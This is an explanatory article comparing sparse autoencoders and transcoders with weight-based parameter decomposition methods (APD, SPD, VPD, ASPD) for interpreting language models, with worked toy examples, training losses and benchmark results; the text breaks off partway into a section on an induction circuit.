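# Parameter components compared with sparse autoencoder features and transcoder latents

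## What is being compared, and why do the two approaches seem to compete?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps by which a trained neural network turns an input into an output. Modern networks are too large to study whole, so they first break them into smaller parts, mainly in one of two ways. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders take the numbers that flow through the network as it processes text and rewrite them as combinations of a few simpler parts. Parameter decomposition instead breaks up the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training that the network uses to compute. The hope is that both approaches will yield thousands of small parts, each simple enough for a person to understand, with only a few at work on any one input.

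It is not settled whether weight-based and activation-based methods divide a network into the same parts, though one might expect them to. The researchers who built the first weight-based methods have argued for them largely by listing problems with activation-based methods.

### Activations, weights and layers

A language model splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point inside the network, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an *activation*. The network multiplies one activation by a rectangular grid of numbers, called a *weight matrix*, to get another. The numbers in these matrices are the network's weights, and they stay the same from one text to the next, while the activations change. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1) turns the activation (3, 4) into (3, 10).

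Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running total for each token called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes an output from that total and adds it back. If the stream at some token holds (1, 0, 2) and a layer produces (0, 5, −1), the next layer receives (1, 5, 1). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) likens the stream to a shared memory, since layers add to it and do not overwrite it.

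Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An *attention layer* moves information between tokens. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", attention can match the second "Aunt" with the first and bring "Sally" forward as a guess at the next word. Several attention heads do this kind of work in parallel within one layer. An *MLP layer* processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron's value, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. In a sentence about Michael Jordan, an MLP layer might combine "Michael Jordan" and "sport" into "basketball".

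Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a small transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its residual stream has 768 numbers per token and its MLP layers have 3,072 neurons, so each of the two matrices in an MLP layer holds about 2.4 million weights. Attention adds four more matrices per layer, for a total of 24 matrices of unlabeled weights.

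### Superposition

A *feature* is roughly a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually assume, as a working hypothesis, that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. For example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". If feature directions had to be at right angles, a vector of 768 numbers could represent at most 768 features.

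Small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

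Five features can share a two-dimensional space only if they are rare enough that they seldom occur together. Suppose each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1, with the arrows spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. When only the first feature is present, the activation measures 1 along its own arrow and 0.31 along each neighbouring arrow, although the neighbouring features are absent. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero (the function that does this is a *ReLU*) removes the false signal and leaves only the first feature. When the first and third features are both present, they measure 0.19 each, while the absent second feature measures 0.62. No threshold can then remove the second feature and keep the other two.

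Superposition, in which a network stores its features on overlapping directions, is one likely reason why neurons make poor units of explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If superposition is the cause, researchers have to find the directions before they can study the features. *Sparsity*, the condition that only a few of many possible parts are active at once, makes this search possible. Researchers usually measure it as L0, the average number of parts active on one token.

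### Three things one can take apart

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) takes apart the result of a computation. It rewrites an activation **x** as

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁(**x**) **d**₁ + f₂(**x**) **d**₂ + …

where the **d**ᵢ are fixed directions, together forming a dictionary, **b** is a constant offset, and each fᵢ(**x**) is the strength of one direction on the current token. Most of these strengths are zero on any given token. The dictionary can be far longer than the activation. Bricken and colleagues worked with 512 neurons and built dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. One entry in such a dictionary, with its direction and its rule for when to fire, is a *latent*. A latent describes something present in the activation and leaves open which weights put it there.

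A *transcoder* decomposes the map from a layer's input to its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain the need for it with an example. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a latent for Polish surnames, just before an MLP layer, helps to activate another latent just after it. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the later latent ever stays off when the Polish one fires. Two SAEs, one on each side of the layer, can't settle this because the original layer, with its thousands of neurons, still sits between them. A transcoder replaces the layer with a much wider one in which few latents fire. Each latent has one vector that determines how strongly it responds to the layer's input and another that it adds to the output. Researchers can use these vectors to calculate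 a connection that holds for all inputs, then multiply it by the latent's strength on a particular input. The vectors are new, and the transcoder contains none of the original layer's weights.

*Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weights into parts. All the weights together form one long vector. Each *parameter component* is a vector with the same number of entries, and the components add up to the original. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. Recalling this fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but the paper proposes that a single vector in weight space implements it. On a text that calls for the fact, changing the weights along that vector changes the output. On any other text, one could *ablate* the component, meaning remove it wholly or partly,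 without changing the output.

Storing a component as large as the whole network takes a lot of memory, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller pieces called *subcomponents*. Each subcomponent is a *rank-one matrix* that forms part of a single weight matrix and is defined by a read vector **v** and a write vector **u**. It takes the dot product of **v** and the incoming activation, then outputs **u** multiplied by the result. For example, if **v** = (1, −1) and **u** = (2, 0, 1), the activation (5, 2) gives a dot product of 5 − 2 = 3, so the output is (6, 0, 3). The activation (4, 4) gives a dot product of 0, so the output is zero. Several subcomponents, in the same matrix or in different ones, can make up a parameter component.

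Requiring the pieces to add up to the original matrix does not determine a unique split. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, can be split into one piece that reads and writes (1, 0) and another that reads and writes (0, 1). It can also be split exactly into pieces that read and write (1, 1) and (1, −1), each scaled by a half. The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either split. But if the activations arriving at it always have the form (a, a) or (a, −a), the first split needs both pieces on every input and the second needs only one. Parameter decomposition chooses between exact splits by how few pieces the network needs on each input, so weight-based methods depend on activations too. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) goes further, arguing that the weights alone do not determine which pieces correspond to anything the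 model does.

### The case against dictionaries

Braun and colleagues turned to weights because of several problems with learned dictionaries. A larger dictionary tends to replace one general latent with several narrower ones (*feature splitting*), so the number of parts depends on the dictionary size the researcher picked. In *feature absorption*, a general latent, say for words that begin with S, fails to fire on "snake" because a more specific latent for snakes fires instead. Dictionaries also leave an error, the part of the activation that the latents do not rebuild, which researchers cannot interpret by reading the latents. And a dictionary for one layer captures only part of a computation that runs over several. Two kinds of dictionary do span layers. A *crosscoder* uses each latent to rebuild activations at several layers at once, and the latents of a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT)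 read at one layer and write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Braun and colleagues reply that a crosscoder still decomposes what the network's mechanisms produce rather than the mechanisms themselves.

In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues put most weight on a different objection, that a transcoder may compute differently from the layer it replaces. A stored table of products and a routine for multiplication give the same answers for every pair of numbers in the table, but studying the table would teach someone very little about the routine or what it does with other pairs. *Mechanistic faithfulness* requires a decomposition to match the original's internal computation as well as its output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that because the transcoder's functions have a different mathematical form from the network's own, it is hard to use a transcoder's account to edit the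 real weights precisely or to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar text.

These objections come from researchers who propose a method of their own, but rivalry does not explain them. Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting themselves, and Dunefsky and colleagues call the transcoder an approximation throughout. The objections also do not show that a weight-based method does better, which would take experiments.

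It is also unclear whether parameter components and features are meant to be the same sort of thing. Braun and colleagues think of parameter components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm" and of features as properties of the input. They propose defining a feature as whatever property of the input activates a particular mechanism. "Cat" would count as a feature if the network has a mechanism for cats, and "cat or car" would count only if it has a mechanism for exactly that combination. The distinction is less clear for transcoders. Braun and colleagues allow that a transcoder can count as a decomposition of a layer's transformation, and Cao and colleagues treat it as a special case of parameter decomposition.

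### How the two lines of work developed

Researchers were already using learned dictionaries to describe activations in 2021 and 2022. The approach became popular for language models in autumn 2023, when Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their sparse autoencoders in October. Cunningham and colleagues had independently developed a similar method. Dunefsky and colleagues followed with transcoders in June 2024, crediting the idea to earlier researchers who had proposed it but not explored it. Crosscoders also appeared in 2024.

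The weight-based approach began in January 2025 with Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), from Braun and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. APD was practical only for toy networks. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) followed in June 2025, after its three authors had moved to the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire published an adversarial version (VPD) in April 2026, in the paper that decomposes the 67-million-parameter model. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues at the University of Florida published Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), which learns activation features and weight components together. They tested it on single weight matrices from pretrained models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters.

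Some researchers have worked on both approaches, so the critics know the older tools well. Lee Sharkey, an author of APD, SPD and VPD, also co-wrote the 2023 sparse autoencoder manuscript by Cunningham and colleagues. Bart Bussmann, who trained the transcoders that the VPD paper compares with its own method, had earlier helped develop a widely used kind of sparse autoencoder. Still, nearly every direct comparison of the two kinds of part comes from a team introducing a method, and that team also chose the models, the measures and the settings for the competing methods.

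Experiments still need to test whether both approaches find the right answer in toy networks, where it is known in advance. In real models, they need to measure how much behaviour each approach leaves unexplained and how many parts it needs to explain the rest. Other open questions are whether weight components avoid splitting and absorption or have the same faults in another form, and how well each approach handles attention and computations that span several layers. If the two approaches find matching parts, choosing between them is mostly a matter of convenience. If they don't, further work has to determine whether one set of parts is wrong or the two sets describe different things.

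## How does each method take an MLP layer apart?

As an example, take an MLP layer with two inputs, *a* and *b*, three neurons and two outputs. Neurons 1 and 2 both receive *a*, and neuron 3 receives *b*. A ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first output is the sum of neurons 1 and 2, and the second output is neuron 3. The input matrix therefore has rows (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output matrix has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For the input (3, 0), the neuron activations are (3, 3, 0) and the output is (6, 0).

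This layer doubles *a* and copies *b*, and outputs zero for either one when it is negative. A transcoder and a weight decomposition can both separate these two operations, but they produce different kinds of parts.

### The transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues define a transcoder with two equations:

**z** = ReLU(W_enc **x** + **b**_enc)

TC(**x**) = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec

Here **x** is the input to the MLP layer. Each latent has a row in the encoder matrix W_enc, an offset in **b**_enc, and a column in the decoder matrix W_dec. The transcoder takes the dot product of the latent's row with **x**, adds the offset, and applies the ReLU to get the latent's strength. With an offset of −1, the latent is active only when the dot product exceeds 1, so a weak false signal from an overlapping direction doesn't activate it. The output is the sum of the decoder columns, each multiplied by its latent's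 strength, plus a constant **b**_dec.

A transcoder needs only two latents to match the three-neuron layer on every possible input. The first has encoder vector (1, 0) and decoder vector (2, 0), the second has (0, 1) for both, and all the offsets are zero. On the input (3, 0), the first latent has strength 3 and the second has strength 0, so the output is 3 × (2, 0) = (6, 0). A transcoder for a real layer with thousands of neurons only approximates that layer.

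To train a transcoder, Dunefsky and colleagues run the original model on text, record what goes into and comes out of the MLP layer, and minimise

‖MLP(**x**) − TC(**x**)‖² + λ × (sum of the latents' strengths)

The first term is the squared distance between the real output and the transcoder's. The second, an *L1 penalty*, increases the loss when many latents are on, and the researcher chooses λ to balance accuracy against sparsity. An SAE uses the same equations, but its target is its own input. The L1 penalty grows with the strength of the active latents as well as their number. With the decoder held fixed and λ = 0.1, the strength that minimizes the loss for the first latent on (3, 0) is about 2.99, so the output is slightly wrong even though an exact one is possible.

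Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, dropped the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the *k* strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. They tried *k* = 32, 64 and 128. TopK keeps the same number of latents on every token, however simple or complicated the token is. BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann helped develop for sparse autoencoders, instead keeps an average of *k* latents per token across a batch. Suppose *k* = 2 and there are two tokens. The latents on the first token have strengths 9, 7, 6 and 1, and those on the second have strengths 3, 1, 0.5 and 0. TopK keeps 9 and 7 on the first token and 3 and 1 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both tokens, so the first token gets three latents (9, 7 and 6) and the second gets one (3). After training, a fixed cut-off usually replaces the comparison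 across the batch, so that a token's latents don't depend on the other texts in the batch. Bushnaq and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both used BatchTopK for the transcoders they compared with weight decompositions.

Sparsity limits what a transcoder can compute. While the same 32 latents stay active, the transcoder acts as a matrix of rank at most 32 (plus a constant), because it can write along only 32 directions. An ordinary ReLU layer with thousands of neurons also acts as a single matrix while the same neurons stay on, but that matrix can have a much higher rank. Paulo and colleagues therefore proposed the *skip transcoder*, which adds a term W_skip **x** to the output. This term approximates the roughly linear part of the layer, and the latents approximate the rest. W_skip isn't constrained to be sparse, so the method doesn't split this part of the computation into smaller pieces,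 and Paulo and colleagues left its analysis to later work.

### Splitting the matrices with VPD

VPD leaves the layer in place and breaks up each of its matrices. It writes a matrix W as

W = **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where each **uv**ᵀ is one subcomponent. The last term, Δ, is the delta component. It is whatever remains of W after one subtracts all the subcomponents, so the sum is exact at every moment of training, including at the start, when the subcomponents are random and Δ makes up the difference.

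In the three-neuron layer, the input matrix splits into two subcomponents, A-in and B-in. A-in reads (1, 0) and writes (1, 1, 0), and B-in reads (0, 1) and writes (0, 0, 1). The output matrix also splits in two. A-out reads (1, 1, 0) and writes (1, 0), and B-out reads (0, 0, 1) and writes (0, 1). Both delta components are zero. On the input (3, 0), A-in reads 3 and writes (3, 3, 0) to the neurons. The ReLU changes nothing. A-out reads 3 + 3 = 6 and writes (6, 0). B-in and B-out both read 0. The output is the same as the transcoder's, and computing it takes two subcomponents, one in each matrix.

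Splitting A-in into one piece for neuron 1 and another for neuron 2 would also be exact, but the input (3, 0) would then need an extra piece. VPD favours splits that use the fewest pieces per input, so it has to determine which pieces each input needs.

VPD estimates the **causal importance** of each subcomponent on each token, a number *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0, you can remove the subcomponent on that token, wholly or partly, without changing the model's final output. If *g* is 1, you can't remove any of it without changing the output. Testing this directly would require running the model once for every combination of removals, so a second neural network, the *causal importance network*, learns to predict *g*.

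For the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a single eight-layer transformer computes the importance values for all 24 matrices. At each token, it takes in the 27,648 activations arriving at the matrices and outputs 38,912 importance values, one per subcomponent. The layer sizes in their paper imply that it has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to analyse. Unlike the language model, it can also use later tokens. This helps, since what a subcomponent computes at "Sally" may matter only because "Aunt" appears again two sentences later. But with a network this large that can also use later tokens, the rule for when the model needs a subcomponent can be complex even if the subcomponent itself is very simple.

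**Masks.** The importance values don't switch subcomponents on and off directly. Instead, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a *mask*

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. If *g* = 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If *g* = 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. If *g* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.5, the mask is 0.7. The delta component always has *g* = 0, which stops VPD from cheating by leaving all of W in Δ, because the model has to keep working when Δ is gone.

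On the input (3, 0), A-in and A-out need *g* = 1, because halving either one changes the output from (6, 0) to (3, 0). B-in and B-out can have *g* = 0, because their input is zero and scaling them doesn't change the output.

VPD chooses *r* separately, so the importance network can only set a lower limit on each mask. Using *g* as the mask would be simpler, but a large importance network could then adjust its values until the output was right for almost any set of subcomponents, and so do the computation itself. Bushnaq and colleagues report that near-perfect reconstruction is trivial to reach this way and does not show whether the decomposition has captured the model's computation.

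**Stochastic reconstruction.** At each training step, VPD draws the *r* values uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the mask for a subcomponent can differ from token to token. For each token, VPD masks a random subset of the 24 matrices, from one to all of them, and leaves the others whole. It then runs the masked model and compares its next-token predictions with the original model's using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

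Random masks remove subcomponents partially and in any combination, which is a much stricter test than removing every unneeded subcomponent at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 10 to some output and another subtracts 10. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant if they were only removed together. Removing only one shifts the output by 10, so both count as important under VPD's rule.

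**Adversarial reconstruction.** Random masks can still miss serious faults. Suppose 100 subcomponents each add 0.1 to some quantity, the model gives the right answer whenever that quantity is above 3, and the importance network has wrongly given all 100 an importance of 0. Random masks average 0.5, so the total is almost always between 4 and 6. The model therefore passes every random test, even though it gives the wrong answer when all 100 masks are set to zero.

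VPD therefore also searches for bad masks by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the *r* values to increase the KL divergence, and trains the decomposition to withstand them. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this adversarial loss, the search could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing. With the rest of training identical, the loss helped most when the *r* values were small (the supposedly unneeded subcomponents were nearly gone), which is where the kind of fault in my hundred-subcomponents example would appear.

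An unrestricted search would also reject good decompositions. When a model stores many circuits in superposition, each idle circuit adds a little positive or negative noise, which mostly cancels. A search that could tune masks to a single text would remove the negative noise and keep the positive, changing the output even though the model wasn't using those circuits. To avoid this, VPD's training keeps one set of *r* values from batch to batch and updates it three times per step, so the search can mainly exploit faults that recur across many texts. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start a fresh search on every batch and use the same *r* values for all its texts.

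Setting *g* = 1 for every subcomponent on every token would satisfy the reconstruction losses, because nothing would be masked. A third loss, **importance minimality**, therefore sums |g|ᵖ over all subcomponents and averages over tokens. The exponent *p* falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 over training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum at *p* = 2 and about 0.40 at *p* = 0.4, so by the end the penalty is closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. Starting with a larger exponent makes early training easier.

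**Frequency minimality.** A rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated mechanisms. For example, if one subcomponent handles French text, another handles computer code, and both write along the same **u**, their sum is also rank-one, and its read vector is the sum of theirs. If French and code never appear on the same token, the merged subcomponent incurs the same importance penalty as the two separate ones, so the previous loss doesn't favor splitting it. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a single subcomponent seemed to do one job when its dot product with the activation was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative.

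The fourth loss multiplies each token's penalty by the logarithm (base 2) of one plus the subcomponent's total use in the batch. In a batch of 1,000 tokens, a subcomponent that 500 tokens need has a penalty of 500 × log₂(501), or about 4,480 before averaging. Two subcomponents that 250 tokens each need have a combined penalty of about 3,990, so this loss favours splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm partly by arguing that a part used more often has to be specified more precisely, but they chose the formula largely because it worked in experiments. They say they aren't confident that any of their losses is the best choice.

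A fifth loss keeps Δ small by penalising the average of its squared entries. In the main run, the total was

0.5 × adversarial + 0.5 × stochastic + 0.0002 × importance + 0.0001 × frequency + 10,000,000 × delta

The last coefficient looks huge because the quantity it multiplies is tiny, about 0.0000024 by the end of training. It needs little tuning, but the importance coefficient needs much more careful tuning. If the importance coefficient is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model badly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once.

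### The two earlier versions

APD worked with full-size components. For each input, it used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, kept the top *k*, and trained those to reproduce the output. A separate penalty encouraged low-rank components. The researcher had to guess *k* in advance, and gradients are often a poor estimate of the effect of removing a component.

SPD switched to subcomponents and replaced the gradients and the fixed *k* with learned importance values and random masks. In the 2025 paper that introduced it, Bushnaq and colleagues gave each subcomponent its own very small importance network, whose only input was that subcomponent's dot product **v**·**x**. VPD replaced these networks with the shared transformer and added the delta component, the adversarial loss and the frequency loss. It also stopped masks from going slightly below zero, which in SPD had made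 training unstable and sometimes split subcomponents unnecessarily.

### How the two kinds of part differ

A transcoder replaces the whole MLP layer, including its neurons and nonlinearity, with its own latents. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the nonlinearity is GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. VPD keeps the neurons and the GELU and changes only the matrices on either side of them.

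The three-neuron layer shows why this might matter. If neuron 2 is deleted, the original layer turns (3, 0) into (3, 0). The weight decomposition gives the same output, because A-out is now 3 + 0. The transcoder matched the original layer on every input, but it has no neuron 2 to delete, so it can't be used to predict the effect of this edit.

A weight decomposition of an MLP layer keeps the original neurons, so anyone tracing a computation has to go through their nonlinearity. If two subcomponents of the input matrix write 3 and −4 to the same neuron, the ReLU outputs 0, but without the second subcomponent it would output 3, so what either subcomponent contributes depends on what the other writes. The latents of a transcoder add up in the output, so the fixed connection between two latents in different layers is a single dot product of the earlier latent's decoder vector with the later latent's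 encoder vector.

The two methods also differ in what makes a part active. In a transcoder, the dot product of the encoder vector with the input determines both whether the latent fires and how strongly, although with BatchTopK the latent must also exceed a cut-off. In VPD, the read vector determines only how large a value the subcomponent reads, and the importance network determines whether the model needs the subcomponent. On the input (−3, 0), A-in reads −3 and writes −3 to neurons 1 and 2, and the ReLU turns both into 0. Removing A-in therefore changes nothing, so its importance can be 0 even though it reads a large value.

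If later layers ignore the first output on some text, A-in and A-out are also unneeded there, however large *a* is. A transcoder latent would still fire, because it is trained only to match the layer's output. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues report two numbers for each subcomponent, its causal importance and its *subcomponent activation*, which is **v**·**x** multiplied by the length of **u**. SPD is closer to the transcoder in this respect, because its importance values depended on **v**·**x** alone. The read direction therefore decided when a subcomponent counted as needed, though through a small learned function and not a simple threshold.

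Researchers choose how many parts each method can use. Paulo and colleagues trained transcoders with between 32,768 and 131,072 latents, and the equations allow more. VPD can use more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns, and it needs to if the matrix operates on features in superposition. For each MLP layer, Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 3,072 subcomponents for the input matrix and 3,584 for the output matrix, although neither matrix can have a rank above 768. They recommend starting with too many and then checking how many have an average importance above a negligible level. In their run, about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents did.

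The last difference is that VPD's subcomponents and Δ must add up to the layer's original weights, so an extra subcomponent is either idle or takes over weights from the others or from Δ. A transcoder's latents only have to produce approximately the right output on the training text, and two transcoders with quite different vectors can do that equally well. More than one set of subcomponents can also add up to the same weights, but the requirement narrows the choice.

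### A transcoder as a weight decomposition

Cao and colleagues show that one can nevertheless write a transcoder in the language of parameter decomposition. In their notation, a weight component contributes

g × (**v**·**x**) × **u**

to the output, where *g* says whether the component is on. Take **v** to be a latent's encoder vector and **u** its decoder vector, and set *g* to 1 when **v**·**x** is positive and 0 otherwise. The contribution is then ReLU(**v**·**x**) × **u**, which is exactly what a transcoder latent adds. Cao and colleagues call this version a PD Transcoder. For the toy transcoder's first latent on (3, 0), *g* is 1, **v**·**x** is 3 and **u** is (2, 0), which gives (6, 0) again.

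So a transcoder is a weight decomposition in which the gate and the read direction are the same vector. ASPD, the method Cao and colleagues favour, separates the two again, with an encoder that gates each component and a separate read vector for its weights. The derivation leaves out offsets, so the match is exact only for transcoders without them. With an offset of −1, a latent whose dot product with the input is 3 has strength 2, whereas a weight component that is on contributes the full 3.

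The rewriting also drops VPD's requirement that the components add up to the original weights. For a transcoder that replaces a whole MLP layer, it isn't clear what they should add up to. In the four-layer model, each **uv**ᵀ from such a transcoder would be a 768 × 768 matrix, while the layer has one matrix that turns 768 numbers into 3,072 and another that turns them back. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting each PD Transcoder to a single matrix, which has no nonlinearity inside. This makes the comparison with VPD cleaner, but it also means that PD Transcoders differ from the transcoders that Dunefsky and colleagues trained.

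The other missing requirement is that leaving an inactive component partly or fully in place should not change the output. The toy transcoder fails this test. On the input (3, −4), the original layer outputs (6, 0), and so does the transcoder, because its second latent is off. Under VPD's rule, the mask for a part that is off can take any value up to 1. Setting it to 1 adds −4 × (0, 1) to the output and gives (6, −4). The weight decomposition passes on the same input. B-in reads −4 and writes −4 to neuron 3, where the layer's original ReLU removes it whatever the mask, while the transcoder has to rely on its gate to remove the second latent's contribution.

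Cao and colleagues tested whether the two requirements help, using one matrix from each of three pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They scored the components by *intruder detection*. They gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B four passages on which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. Each score is an average over 200 components.

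| PD Transcoder version | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither requirement | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Must sum to the weights | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Must survive random ablation | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Both requirements lowered the scores, and the ablation requirement took them close to chance. Cao and colleagues used a simplified ablation test that randomly turned each inactive component fully on or fully off. It had no adversarial search, which they could not add without substantially changing the architecture. The toy example suggests one reason for the drop. When the gate and the read direction are the same vector, switching an inactive component back on is harmless only if its dot product is close to zero, which is hard to achieve when directions overlap. VPD has a separate gate, so it doesn't face this problem in the same form. When Cao and colleagues removed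 the ablation loss from a version of VPD, its scores fell from 0.43 to 0.28 on GPT-2 small but rose slightly on the two larger models.

Intruder detection measures whether a component fires on passages that resemble one another. A judge reading those passages can't check whether the parts match how the network computes, which is what the sum and ablation requirements are meant to ensure. Cao and colleagues accept part of this argument. They left both losses out of their own method, but they still expect the ablation loss to be useful for editing, because it pushes training towards components that can be removed in any combination. They doubt whether training can produce such components.

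## Do the two methods find the known mechanisms in toy models?

Nobody knows the right way to divide a large language model into parts, so researchers can't check a decomposition against a known answer. But in a very small network trained on a simple task, they can often work out which weights the network needs for which inputs. They can then run a method on the network and check whether it finds those parts.

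SPD found the expected parts, with small errors, in every toy model its developers reported. Results for transcoders and sparse autoencoders are more mixed, but they come from different networks, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

### Features in superposition

The first test was the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, the network that squeezes five features into two dimensions. Its formula is

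**x̂** = ReLU(WᵀW**x** + **b**)

W has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. When only the third feature is present, with strength 0.8, W**x** is 0.8 times the third column and the other four columns contribute nothing. The natural parts are therefore five rank-one matrices, each a copy of W with all but one column set to zero. Standard factorisations such as singular value decomposition return at most two parts for a matrix of rank two, so they can't find these five.

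Braun and colleagues ran APD on this network and on a larger one that stores 40 features in 10 dimensions. To score the result, they found, for each column of W, the component whose matching column had the highest cosine similarity to it (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), and averaged these similarities over the columns. They also divided the length of the component's column by the length of the column of W. Bushnaq and colleagues used the same two scores for SPD.

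| Network | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with hidden identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with hidden identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD's components pointed in the right directions but were 7 to 11 percent too short. Braun and colleagues suspect this is because two of APD's losses conflict, one that rewards matching the output and one that penalises large singular values in the components. SPD has no singular-value penalty. APD was also fragile. It worked on the five-feature network only after Braun and colleagues changed how it estimates each component's importance, and the same change didn't help on their other networks.

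The direction score can't show on its own that a method has separated the features. A single APD component equal to the whole of W would score exactly 1, because all its columns match. Braun and colleagues' plots of the components do show one feature in each. A single SPD component can't score well this way on the five-feature network, because it has rank one, so its columns all lie along one line, while the five columns of W point along five different lines.

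The last two rows of the table describe a harder network, which Bushnaq and colleagues made by inserting an identity matrix between W and Wᵀ. Nearly every input needs the whole identity matrix but only one or a few columns of W. In the small network, SPD found five subcomponents for W and two for the identity matrix, and left the others close to zero. In the larger network it found 40 and 10. The two subcomponents of the small identity matrix are only meaningful as a pair, because the network uses both on almost every input and any two rank-one matrices that add up to the identity would work as well. The researchers could see which subcomponents belonged together in these toy models, but they would need a separate method to group them in a language model.

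### More functions than neurons

The toy model of superposition only stores features. Braun and colleagues wanted a network that also computes on more features than it has neurons, so they trained one with 100 inputs, a 1,000-dimensional residual stream and a single MLP layer of 50 neurons. For each input *x*, the network should output *x* + ReLU(*x*), so 0.75 becomes 1.5 and −0.75 stays the same. The residual stream carries *x* forward, and the MLP layer has to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

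APD started with 130 components for the 100 functions, because some components stop responding to any input during training. Braun and colleagues measured how much each neuron contributes to each function by multiplying how strongly the neuron reads the input by how strongly it affects the matching output. For each function, one component used roughly the same neurons as the original network. They then removed half of the components at random. The output barely changed for most inputs when the relevant component stayed, but changed a lot when it was removed. Some components also carried part of a second function, so removing them sometimes damaged an output they weren't supposed to affect.

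SPD split the MLP layer's input matrix more cleanly than APD did, into 100 subcomponents with one function each. APD split the output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per function, but SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that were all active on any input, which amounts to one component of rank 50.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure which answer was right. They concluded that SPD's was, and attributed APD's answer to a badly chosen *k*, the number of components it may use. When they set SPD's importance penalty too high, it also split the output matrix into about one piece per function, but the importance values fell far below 1 and the reconstruction got worse. This is decent evidence for the rank-50 answer, but it isn't a check against a known mechanism, because the researchers took the mechanism for this matrix from the decomposition.

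Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the network itself doesn't really compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Each input enters the residual stream along its own random direction. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 0.03, so the residual stream leaks roughly 3 percent of each input into every other output. The correct answers contain no leak, so the MLP layer can lower its error by correcting for it. Bhagat and colleagues separated this effect from the ReLU functions and found that the network's advantage over one that computes only 50 functions grew with the size of the leak and vanished without it.

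Stefan Heimersheim, a core contributor to APD, supervised the team that raised the objection. Braun and colleagues had already chosen the name "compressed computation" because they suspected that their network might not rely on sparse inputs the way true computation in superposition does.

Despite this objection, the components do match the trained network's own weights. But the experiment was meant to show that weight decomposition can separate functions that share neurons through superposition, and the network probably doesn't contain any such functions. The results on several layers have the same weakness because they come from the same task.

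### An induction circuit and two sentences

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to attention. They generated sequences of random tokens with a special token S inserted at a random place and again at the end. In the sequence 7, 3, S, 9, 4, 1, S, the network has to predict 9, the token that followed the first S.

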